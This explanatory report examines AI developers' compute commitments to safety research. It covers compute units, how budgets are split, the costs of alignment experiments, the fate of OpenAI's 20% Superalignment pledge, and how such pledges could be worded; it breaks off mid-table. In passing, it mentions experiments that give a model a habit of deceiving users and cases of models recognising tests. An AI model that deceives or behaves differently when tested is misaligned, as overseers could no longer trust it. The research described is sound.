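# Compute commitments from AI developers to safety research: how they are secured and whether they can be relied on

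## What a compute commitment is and why safety researchers seek one

A compute commitment is an AI developer's promise to give a stated amount or share of its computing power to a specific purpose, in this case AI safety research. The best-known example is OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to give its Superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. Members of the team say OpenAI did not keep that pledge. Researchers seek such commitments because many of their experiments run on very large models, and the companies that build those models also control the chips.

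A commitment's stated purpose matters as much as its percentage. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems, including systems more capable than people, act as their developers and users intend. Safety work includes alignment research as well as testing, monitoring, misuse prevention and content filtering. A promise of 10% of compute for safety work may leave alignment researchers with very little if most of it goes to filters on a commercial product.

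### Compute and its units

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train, test and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. Compute is the biggest expense for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

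Compute is easiest to picture as a number of chips. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) made by Nvidia, though Google and Amazon design their own. Because newer chips do far more work than older ones, analysts convert counts of different chips into equivalents of one model, Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives estimates for the end of 2025 in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its median estimates range from about 615,000 H100-equivalents at SpaceXAI to 1.74 million at OpenAI, with Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's frontier laboratory in between. The uncertainty is wide, and Google DeepMind may have had anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

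The GPU-hour, one chip used for one hour, adds time to the count, and it is the unit in which customers usually rent chips. Researchers who want to compare the size of two experiments more often count operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the conversion from one to the other:

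GPU-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a job achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for ordinary training, a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for an H100-class chip, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. A job of 10²⁴ operations at 25% utilisation therefore takes about 1.1 million GPU-hours and costs about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Across their full ranges, the same job could cost anywhere from $1.2 million to $5.6 million, so the number of operations that a promise in dollars buys depends heavily on utilisation and price.

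The fourth measure is electrical power, the one OpenAI has used to disclose its growth, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Over those two years its power capacity rose about ninefold, while its computing capacity rose about seventeenfold by Epoch AI's estimate, because newer chips do more work per watt. In OpenAI's data centers, 100 megawatts ran the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s on average in 2023 and about 90,000 by the end of 2025. A safety team promised 100 megawatts rather than 50,000 H100s would therefore have gained computing capacity as chips improved.

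### How a large developer divides its compute

Developers use compute mainly for final training runs, research experiments, and inference. A final training run produces the model that the company releases. Research experiments happen before and alongside that run, and include smaller trial runs, generating synthetic training data, testing new ideas, and training whole models that are never released. Inference means running a finished model, either for customers or for the company's own staff.

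Final training runs account for a small share of developers' spending on research and development (R&D) compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of released models. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Even so, the compute that alignment researchers could most easily use is mainly in the pool for experiments, where they compete with colleagues working on making models more capable.

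The split between R&D and inference varies more, by company and by year. The 2024 and 2025 figures in the table come largely from press reports that Epoch AI gathered. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference for users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
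| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | Denain and Wu; Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion, including internal use of Claude | $2.4 billion, plus up to $0.6 billion for free access | Tom's Hardware |

None of these figures isolates safety, but Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives one that does. About 6% of the company's R&D compute went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and evaluations in that category. For research that AI systems carried out themselves, the safety share was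 12%. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The figures cover only one week, which Anthropic chose, and the company classified the work itself.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If two-thirds of that went to R&D, as in the first half of the year, 6% of the R&D portion would be roughly $30 million a week.

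### What alignment researchers do with it

Developers rarely publish the cost of a single safety experiment, but Denain and Wu's conversion and a common rule of thumb together give a rough estimate. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a small unit of text), and running it takes about two. As an example, a hypothetical model might have 100 billion parameters and use H100-class chips at $2 an hour.

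Many alignment experiments involve training a model to test a method. For example, a researcher might give a model a known flaw, such as a habit of deceiving its user in certain situations, and then check whether a proposed training method removes the flaw or only hides it. Training the model further on a billion tokens takes about 670 GPU-hours at 25% utilisation and costs about $1,300. Because a single run is weak evidence, the researcher repeats it with variations, and thirty runs cost about $40,000. Some methods change what the model learns from the beginning, for instance by removing dangerous material from its training text, and a fair test of these requires training a model from scratch. On ten trillion tokens, that takes close to seven million GPU-hours and costs more than $13 million, ten thousand times as much as the short run.

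Interpretability researchers need a different kind of access because they study a model's internal activity. They run a large body of text through the model, record the activity at one or more of its layers, and train a second network to break that activity down into components that a person can recognise. Running ten billion tokens through the model and recording the activity takes roughly 2,200 GPU-hours, or about $4,500. Training the second network takes additional compute, and researchers often train a separate one for each layer.

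A single evaluation costs less, but researchers run many of them. Suppose a team gives a model 1,000 tasks, with ten attempts at each and up to 100,000 tokens per attempt. Inference uses chips less efficiently than training does. At 10% utilisation, the evaluation would take about 560 GPU-hours and cost a little over $1,000. The team has to repeat it for each new version of the model, and often for each change to the model's instructions or safeguards.

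These sums leave out failed jobs and idle time, and real models differ widely in size. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives a similar cost, roughly $18,000 of compute, for an early automated alignment research project that nine AI agents carried out in 800 cumulative hours. On the estimate above, one week of Anthropic's safety compute would pay for more than 1,600 projects of that size.

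So an ordinary alignment experiment does not strain a large developer's budget. Demand is heavy when studies train large models from scratch, when a big team runs many experiments at once, and when a job needs many chips at the same time until it finishes.

Other alignment work needs hardly any compute. Developing mathematical theory, analyzing how a system might evade oversight, designing evaluations and reading a model's transcripts closely all depend mainly on people's time, and researchers can try out many ideas on a small model. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic cautioned that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety because some of the research relies more on human expertise. A low share of compute for safety is therefore weak evidence of neglect on its own, but it is stronger evidence if researchers have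 experiments ready and cannot get the chips to run them.

### Why a budget for this quarter is not enough

A safety team's compute needs change as the company's models do, so requesting compute every three months may not be enough. A method that works on last year's model may fail on a more capable one, and some of the behaviour that worries researchers, such as models recognising that they are being tested, may be rare or absent in weaker systems. Researchers therefore want to experiment on current models, and the same experiment takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed allocation also becomes a smaller share of the company's compute as the total grows. By Epoch AI's estimates, 10,000 H100-equivalents would have been almost 10% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023 and 0.6% two years later.

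Developers also buy capacity long before they use it. Anthropic attributes its recent revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it purchased 12 to 18 months ahead. Tom's Hardware notes that the short-term capacity Anthropic buys to fill gaps usually costs more per unit. If the company doesn't account for the safety team's future needs when it signs those contracts, the team must later take chips that others already plan to use.

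Safety researchers increasingly compete for compute with the part of the company that serves customers. Anthropic told investors that customer demand exceeds its available compute. An informal analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the industry's supply of tokens grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that by May 2026 GPU-hour prices had risen around 30% that year, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded that even record capital spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand.

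According to its accounts, Anthropic earned about $1.14 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute to serve customers in the first half of 2025, and about $6.80 a year later. These are averages, and an additional chip might earn less. But a manager who assigns a chip to alignment research now gives up much more revenue than before, so the temptation to use it for customers instead has grown. A commitment made when chips were less valuable offers some protection against that temptation.

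A developer could reasonably object to promising compute early because nobody yet knows how much alignment research will be able to use well. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines this problem with an economic model of a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the constant-share rules it simulated, committing before the productivity of safety research was known had little downside, unless the safety work also advanced capabilities. That exception may cover a lot of work, given that Anthropic needed a rule for counting work that does both. The result also depends on assumed values rather than any real company's records, but it suggests that uncertainty about future needs is a poor reason by itself to refuse all commitments.

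### The forms a commitment takes

A developer may promise a share of its compute to one named team, as OpenAI did. The team's members then know the compute is meant for them and can tell whether they receive it. But the company can reorganise or close the team, and it may then be unclear who is entitled to the compute.

A commitment to give a share of compute to all safety work does not depend on one team's survival, but it leaves open what counts as safety work. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a hypothetical example in which a developer devotes 4% of its compute to research that does not advance capabilities and another 4% to classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for misuse. The developer's safety share is 8% if classifiers count and 4% if they don't. Some advocates want the share to rise as models become more capable. A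 pseudonymous forum writer, ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, calls for a 25% share by the time models score 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, well above the 169 that the post gives for the strongest public model. The 25% figure is based on the safety costs of nuclear plants, not on an estimate of how much compute safety research needs.

A related proposal is to limit capability research, but this would not guarantee that the freed compute goes to safety research. In Larsen and Dean's example, cutting capability research from 64% to 19% of compute raises customers' share from 19% to 51%, while research that does not advance capabilities gains only seven percentage points. A safety team that wants the freed compute still needs its own minimum allocation.

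That minimum can also be an absolute amount, in chips, GPU-hours, megawatts or dollars. An absolute amount is easy to plan around and does not fall if the company shrinks, but it matters less as the company grows. The same is true of a fixed-base share, which is a percentage of the compute the company held on one date. A running share is a percentage of whatever compute the company has in each period.

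Ring-fenced compute is capacity that management cannot reassign without following a set procedure, so the promise covers control as well as quantity. Anthropic manages compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", which lets it move chips quickly to where they are most useful. Under such an arrangement, a safety team might receive its full share over a year and still lose its chips in the weeks before a product launch, halfway through a long experiment. Ring-fencing prevents that, but it leaves some chips idle when the team has nothing to run, unless others may borrow them and must return them.

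Finally, a developer can give researchers outside the company credits for time on rented chips or for use of its models. Supporting outsiders matters for findings that might embarrass the developer. Researchers with model credits can run evaluations, but in most cases they cannot record a model's internal activity or retrain it freely, because both require the model's parameters. Credits for rented chips allow any experiment on models whose parameters are public. Chip credits stated in dollars buy fewer GPU-hours when chip prices rise, as they did in 2026.

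## OpenAI's 20% pledge and what became of it

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after it announced the pledge. The wording of the pledge is public, and one of the team's two leaders said publicly that he had struggled to get compute. The figures for how little the team received come from anonymous sources who spoke to journalists. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was keeping the pledge, and that it had never been for one team alone.

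### From a prize to an in-house team

Before OpenAI created the team, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked about endowing a prize, according to an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Over several meetings in the spring of 2023, Farrow and Marantz write, Altman stopped mentioning the prize and argued for a team inside the company instead.

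The change left OpenAI's management in control of the resources. OpenAI could not easily have taken back money it had already put into an endowment, whereas an in-house team would depend on management for all its compute. However, the team could work directly on OpenAI's unreleased models, which outside prize-winners could not expect to do.

### What OpenAI announced in July 2023

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist, set out the plan on 5 July in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They wanted to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people, within four years. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on vast amounts of compute so that it could work out how to align more capable systems.

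OpenAI stated the pledge twice in its announcement, in different words. In the opening paragraph, it said it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, it dedicated the same 20% "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the team its chief basic research bet but expected many other teams to contribute, from developing new methods to scaling them up for deployment. Farrow and Marantz wrote that the compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars.

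Read alone, the opening suggests that the compute belonged to the new team. In the later passage, it is for a research problem, regardless of who works on it. Both versions are much narrower than AI safety as a whole. OpenAI said it was already working to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, disinformation and bias, and that the new team's research would add to this work.

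The words "secured to date" limited the pledge to compute OpenAI had already obtained, but many people dropped or blurred them. The South China Morning Post's headline said the project would use a fifth of OpenAI's compute power, and its article applied the 20% to compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which readers could take to include future purchases. Leike himself posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

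### How Leike justified the figure

Leike explained the pledge in two long podcast interviews that summer, which are the best record of what the team's leaders thought they had been promised. When Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, asked why the figure was 20% rather than 5% or 80%, Leike said it had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious. He believed it was the largest single investment anyone had made in alignment, and possibly larger than all the others combined. A much higher figure would have raised doubts about whether OpenAI could deliver it, because the company needed a lot of compute to train its frontier models.

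Leike also said that "secured to date" meant everything OpenAI had access to at the time plus everything it had ordered, so the 20% applied to more chips than were running in July 2023. Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep to the same proportion as it acquired more compute. Leike said that would depend on how things went, because the team might need much less than 20%, or it might need a lot more and have to ask for it.

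The team was small for such a large allocation, with about 20 people. Leike expected it to have around 30 by the end of the year and probably never more than a hundred. He wanted the compute for methods that improve as researchers use more of it, an approach he summarised as turning compute into alignment. One such method has AI models criticise another model's work, so that a person can judge it more reliably. Another uses one model to explain the internal parts of a second. OpenAI had already tried this by having GPT-4 write explanations for the individual neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model, though Leike said most of the explanations were not very good. An automated alignment researcher would need the most compute, because OpenAI could run many copies of it at once. The pledge assured the team that it would have enough compute if the approach worked.

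In August 2023 Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggested that the team might have an extremely large amount of compute per person. Leike said this was the wrong way to think about it, because the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", and another team good at scaling up methods might end up using a lot of it.

Wiblin also passed on a listener's worry that OpenAI might be increasing its investment in capabilities much faster than in alignment. Leike replied that the pledge should be compared with earlier spending on alignment, and was far more than a threefold increase. He was fairly confident that the team could get more compute if it had a good plan for using it. He also took the pledge as evidence of OpenAI's sincerity, since nobody had forced the company to make it.

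These interviews partly support OpenAI. Leike agreed that the compute was not reserved for his team, and he did not expect to use all of it immediately. He told Wiblin that no existing method was ready to run at scale. The timetable he gave Filan allowed about two years to find suitable techniques and about three to have the automated researcher mostly finished. Low compute use in the first year would have fit that plan. But Leike also expected OpenAI to provide compute when his team had a good use for it, and the team's later experience was very different.

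### Quarterly budgets and refused requests

The team's compute came out of OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune magazine in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

OpenAI's researchers could also request extra capacity, known inside the company as flex compute, between budget rounds. The sources said that leadership routinely rejected the Superalignment team's requests, even though the team's total compute was far below the promised level. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among the executives involved in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's requests for comment.

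According to one source, OpenAI never told the team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Without a schedule, the team could not prove that any one quarter's budget broke the promise, and a manager could turn down any request by saying that the compute would come later.

Kahn's article does not give the team's budget, the number of requests it made or the reasons management gave for refusing them. Any one refusal might have been sensible, for instance if an experiment was poorly designed or another project was more urgent. Routine refusals are harder to justify on those grounds when the team was so far below its promised share. The account is stronger because six people agree on it, although people close to the same team are likely to share its view of events.

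Despite the shortage, the team published a paper in December 2023 on experiments in which a less powerful model successfully controlled a more powerful one. The experiments were a small-scale version of people supervising systems smarter than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

### The loss of Sutskever

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. When OpenAI's staff rebelled, Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing. Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever left the board. Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. Some reports said he continued to lead the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said that after Thanksgiving he had no access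 to its work and no role in directing it.

The sources considered the loss of Sutskever serious because he was the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. Five said the team's difficulties worsened after the board crisis. Another disagreed and said the problems had existed from the start.

If the problems began in November, the most likely explanation is that the team lost its sponsor and had nothing else to protect its budget. If they began in July, OpenAI probably never set the compute aside, and Sutskever's influence did not secure it even while he was there. Both explanations could be partly true, since the team could have had too little compute from the start and then received even less. Leike's public statement refers to "the past few months", which fits a later decline but does not show that the team had enough compute before then.

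### The resignations and the end of the team

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation the same week. In a series of posts on 17 May, Leike wrote that safety culture and processes at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute" and that "it was getting harder and harder" to get crucial research done. In the passages Kahn quotes, he did not give a percentage or mention the 20%, so his statement supports the claim that the team was short of compute, but not any particular figure for the shortfall.

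OpenAI then told the team's remaining 25 or so members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said that the company needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. The pledge had been for research on future models, but Kahn describes their plans as putting much more weight on testing models already in development than on theoretical approaches to making future, more powerful models safe.

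Other safety researchers left as well. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated that nearly half of the staff who had once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because some feared losing their jobs and others feared losing shares they had already earned. At the time, OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which let the company take back their shares if they broke it. Altman said he had not known about this provision, was embarrassed by it and had never used it, and that OpenAI was changing its exit paperwork. The people who knew how much compute the team received therefore had a strong financial reason not to disclose it.

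### What OpenAI told the Senate

Two months later, in a U.S. Senate letter (2024) dated 22 July, Brian Schatz and four other senators asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to research on AI safety. If it did, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if it did not, the actual percentage.

The wording of the question made it easier for OpenAI to answer yes. The senators referred to "AI safety", a much wider category than superintelligence alignment, and left out "secured to date". They also asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could say yes without giving a number.

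Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would continue to uphold its promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He wrote that OpenAI had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured, and had always intended them for safety efforts across the company rather than for a specific team. In his statement on the pledge, he did not give the share that OpenAI had delivered so far.

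Altman repeated the position the next day, writing in a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". He introduced this with "as we said last july", although the wording differed from the July pledge in several ways.

| Statement | Share | Base | Purpose | Period |
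|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, opening | 20% | Compute secured to date | "This effort", after introducing the new team | None stated for the compute |
| OpenAI's announcement, later passage | 20% | Compute secured to date | Solving superintelligence alignment | Next four years |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | At least 20% | Compute OpenAI had secured | AI safety across the company | Multiple years |
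| Altman's post in Engadget, August 2024 | At least 20% | "The computing resources", with no date | Safety efforts across the company | None stated |

The 2023 announcement supports OpenAI's claim that the compute was not only for the Superalignment team. OpenAI wrote that it expected contributions from many teams, and Leike told Wiblin much the same a month later. But the announcement does not support the change of purpose from superintelligence alignment to safety in general. OpenAI had described work on the safety of its current products as separate and already under way. Leike did too, telling Wiblin that preventing misuse and fixing weaknesses in current models would continue as part of the ChatGPT product.

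That change could make a large difference to the total. Leike told Filan that aligning OpenAI's current models had become a very large project, probably involving more than a hundred people and possibly hundreds. If the compute for that project counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could meet much of its commitment with work it would have done anyway. The shortfall that Kahn's sources described would then be compatible with OpenAI's claim to be keeping its promise, because the two sides would be counting different compute, but superintelligence alignment would still get far less than the 2023 announcement implied.

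Altman's version also gives no date for the compute. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* described it as a pledge of at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources. Because OpenAI is growing so quickly, that would be a much larger promise than 20% of what it had secured by July 2023. Kwon's letter kept the original base by referring to resources the company "had secured".

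### The New Yorker's figures

The Fortune article established that the team received much less than 20%, but not how much less. In an April 2026 article quoted by thezvi, Farrow and Marantz reported that four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put the figure at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips.

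Four people giving a similar range is better evidence than one person's guess, but some of them may also have spoken to Fortune two years earlier, so the two articles may not be independent. Tech Brew's report of the 1% to 2% figure only summarises the New Yorker's article, so it adds no confirmation.

The four people's figure is also a percentage of the company's compute, whereas OpenAI promised a percentage of what it had secured by July 2023, including chips on order. A team with 2% of the company's compute would have had 5% of that base, an equal yearly share of the pledge, only if the company's total had grown to two and a half times the base. At any likely rate of growth over the team's ten months, the range therefore falls well short of an equal share. It does not by itself rule out a plan to provide most of the compute in the final year, but the people who spoke to Fortune and the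 New Yorker did not describe such a plan.

If the 1% to 2% was a share of chips rather than of computing capacity, the team's real share would have been even lower, because its chips were older. According to Farrow and Marantz, the researchers believed that OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money. As the article presents it, OpenAI disputes this reason for the allocation but does not give a different figure for the team's share.

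Farrow and Marantz also report that when Leike complained to Murati about the shortage, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. This is hard to reconcile with Leike's explanation in 2023 that he and his colleagues had kept the figure low enough to be believable. It also seems inconsistent with Kwon's assurance to the senators that OpenAI was upholding the commitment. Murati may have meant that 20% for one team was unrealistic, while Kwon was counting safety work across the company. If so, Murati and Leike both took the promise to be for the team at the time, despite Kwon's later claim that OpenAI had always intended it for the whole company. However, this inference depends on the exact wording of a reported conversation.

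Leike told the New Yorker on the record that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool", though he had by then left OpenAI for Anthropic, one of its main competitors. His remark suggests that OpenAI benefited from the promise immediately, because it gave researchers who cared about alignment a reason to stay. thezvi is especially critical of this sequence, in which a company proposes a commitment itself, people make decisions based on it, and the company then says it was never realistic.

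By 2026 OpenAI seemed less sure what counted as safety work. Altman told the New Yorker that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the magazine asked to interview researchers working on existential safety (preventing risks to humanity's survival), a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing", according to Tech Brew. One representative's confusion is weak evidence of how OpenAI allocates its compute. But Altman's phrase could cover a lot of work that the 2023 announcement did not, which makes a company-wide total less informative unless OpenAI also publishes what it counted.

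### The Musk trial and the time remaining

Several people with direct knowledge of these events testified in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, an early funder, accused OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. His lawyers used testimony from Sutskever, Murati and the former board member Helen Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

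The advisory jury sided with OpenAI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU reported in *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Those claims were about OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so their dismissal does not settle whether the company delivered the compute it had promised.

The four years in the original announcement end in July 2027, so on the most literal reading, OpenAI still has time to provide the compute. Doing so would now take a much smaller share of its resources. By Epoch AI's estimates, 20% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2023 was a little over 1% of what it had two years later. The total used in the pledge would be somewhat different, because OpenAI fixed it in July 2023 and Leike included chips on order. Late delivery could still support research on superintelligence alignment, but it would not help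 the team that had asked for the chips, which OpenAI disbanded in 2024.

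## How to word a pledge so that it can be kept or broken

Two people with the same company records should be able to agree on whether the company kept its pledge. According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never had clear metrics for calculating the 20% in its pledge, so they could not have agreed on whether OpenAI kept it.

### The base

The base is the amount the percentage applies to. A developer could count the compute it is running, has under contract, or plans to buy. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts running at the end of 2025. According to a January 2026 letter to the company from Senator Elizabeth Warren, it had also agreed to buy at least 10 gigawatts from Nvidia, $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and $300 billion from Oracle. A fifth of the Nvidia order would be at least 2 gigawatts, more than everything OpenAI was running.

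Planned spending is a poor base for a percentage pledge because a company can revise its plans at any time. In February 2026 Futurism, citing CNBC, reported that OpenAI was telling investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, down from $1.4 trillion. A fifth of the planned spending, if pledged to a safety team, would have fallen from $280 billion to about $120 billion. Contracts are firmer, but they can also leave room for change. Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company keeps its contracts flexible and releases capital in stages as demand appears.

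Compute in use is the easiest of the three to measure, but the drafter still has to specify whose chips count. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI does not control. Epoch AI estimates that including these chips would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, and by 50% at most. It makes sense to exclude them, since OpenAI cannot reassign them to a safety team, but the pledge should state the exclusion.

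A running share should also be based on average capacity in the quarter when the researchers receive the compute. A company that triples its capacity every year grows by about 32% a quarter, so 20% of last quarter's capacity is only about 15% of this quarter's.

### The schedule: a worked example

Suppose a company has 100 units of capacity in the first year, 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth. That makes 4,000 unit-years in all, where a unit-year is one unit of capacity for one year. At the start, with 100 units secured, the company promises, in OpenAI's words, "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This promise can be read in at least four ways.

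| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total unit-years | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 5 units every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| The same 20 unit-years, mostly in year four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20% of each year's capacity | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |

The largest total, 800 unit-years, is 40 times the smallest, 20. If the company gives researchers a fifth of its original chips for four years, they get 80 unit-years. If it treats a fifth of those chips' output for one year as the whole promise, they get 20, and without a schedule the company can deliver nearly all of it at the end. To reach 800, one has to ignore "to date" and treat the promise as a running share of the company's compute.

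The word "secured" is also ambiguous, because it could include chips on order. Leike said OpenAI's base did include them. On that basis, if the company had already ordered the 200 units that arrive in year two, the 20% would apply to 300 units. Researchers would get 20 units in the first year and 60 in each of the next three, for a total of 200 unit-years instead of 80.

The example assumes that capacity triples each year, which is close to OpenAI's record. By Friar's figures, the company's power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Outside forecasts that Epoch AI cites put it at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, 25 to 30 times the 2023 level of 0.2 gigawatts. In the example, the fourth year's capacity is 27 times the first year's. However, OpenAI's figures are for the end of each year, and its computing capacity grew faster than its power, about fourfold a year by Epoch AI's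 estimate. At that rate, the four-year total would be 8,500 unit-years, 20 units every year would be less than 1% of it, and the largest reading of the pledge would be 85 times the smallest. If capacity did not grow, 20 units every year and 20% of each year's capacity would be the same promise.

A developer may have good reasons to deliver more compute later, for instance if the methods are not yet ready to run at scale, as in Leike's plan. But research done early can inform more models. In Gan's economic model, the preferred schedule for safety compute taken from customers is weighted more towards the early years than customers' own use is. This schedule lowers the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 75% at full speed to 51%, and from an assumed 25% to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those under the best rule he tested that also cuts capability research. These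 numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that a drafter can leave open which other use the chips come from and concentrate on when researchers receive them.

Whatever schedule the parties choose, the pledge should state a minimum for each quarter and what happens if the company misses it. If the company can make up a shortfall unit for unit, it gains by waiting, because its capacity grows. The 20 units it owes in year one are a fifth of its capacity at the time, but less than 1% by year four. A better rule carries the shortfall over in percentage points, so a company that falls five points short in one quarter owes five points more in the next.

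A pledge can also depend on capability instead of dates, as in ptd's proposal for a 25% share once models score 205 on Epoch AI's index. The obligation then grows with the risk, even if progress is faster than expected. But a developer may use a model internally for months before an outside organisation scores it, so the pledge has to cover unreleased models and name who scores them.

### What an allocation of 1% to 2% would breach

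The New Yorker's sources said the Superalignment team received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute. In the first year of the example, that is one to two units. That amount would breach a promise of 20 units or even five, but not the back-loaded schedule, which requires only one unit that year.

Growth during the year makes little difference. If capacity rose steadily from 100 units to 300, a 2% allocation would reach five units only after about ten months, roughly as long as the Superalignment team existed. The reported allocation is therefore too small under either even schedule.

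The results change if the company keeps giving the team 1% to 2% of its compute as it grows. In year two the team would have three to six units, which could satisfy a promise of five. By year four it would have 27 to 54, more than a promise of 20 requires. Over the four years it would receive 40 to 80 unit-years, at least twice the smallest reading. At a constant 2%, the total equals the 80 unit-years that 20 units a year would provide, but the team would receive two-thirds of it in the final year. The company could truthfully report that it had delivered the full amount, even though the researchers had only a tenth of their promised compute in the first year. The running share is the only reading the company would not meet, because the team would receive at most a tenth of that share in every year.

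### The recipient and the definition of safety work

All of this assumes that only one team's compute counts toward the pledge, and OpenAI disputes this about its own pledge. A drafter can avoid such a dispute by stating what the compute is for and which person or team controls it. The pledge then needs a rule for naming a successor, so that closing the team does not end the obligation.

How a pledge defines its purpose can change the total as much as the base does. Suppose that in year one, when the company has 100 units, it uses two for alignment research, two for testing models before release, four for classifiers that screen for misuse (the same share as in Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company), and eight for monitoring 40 units of inference.

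| What counts towards the promise | Units in year 1 | Portion of the promised 20 |
|---|---|---|
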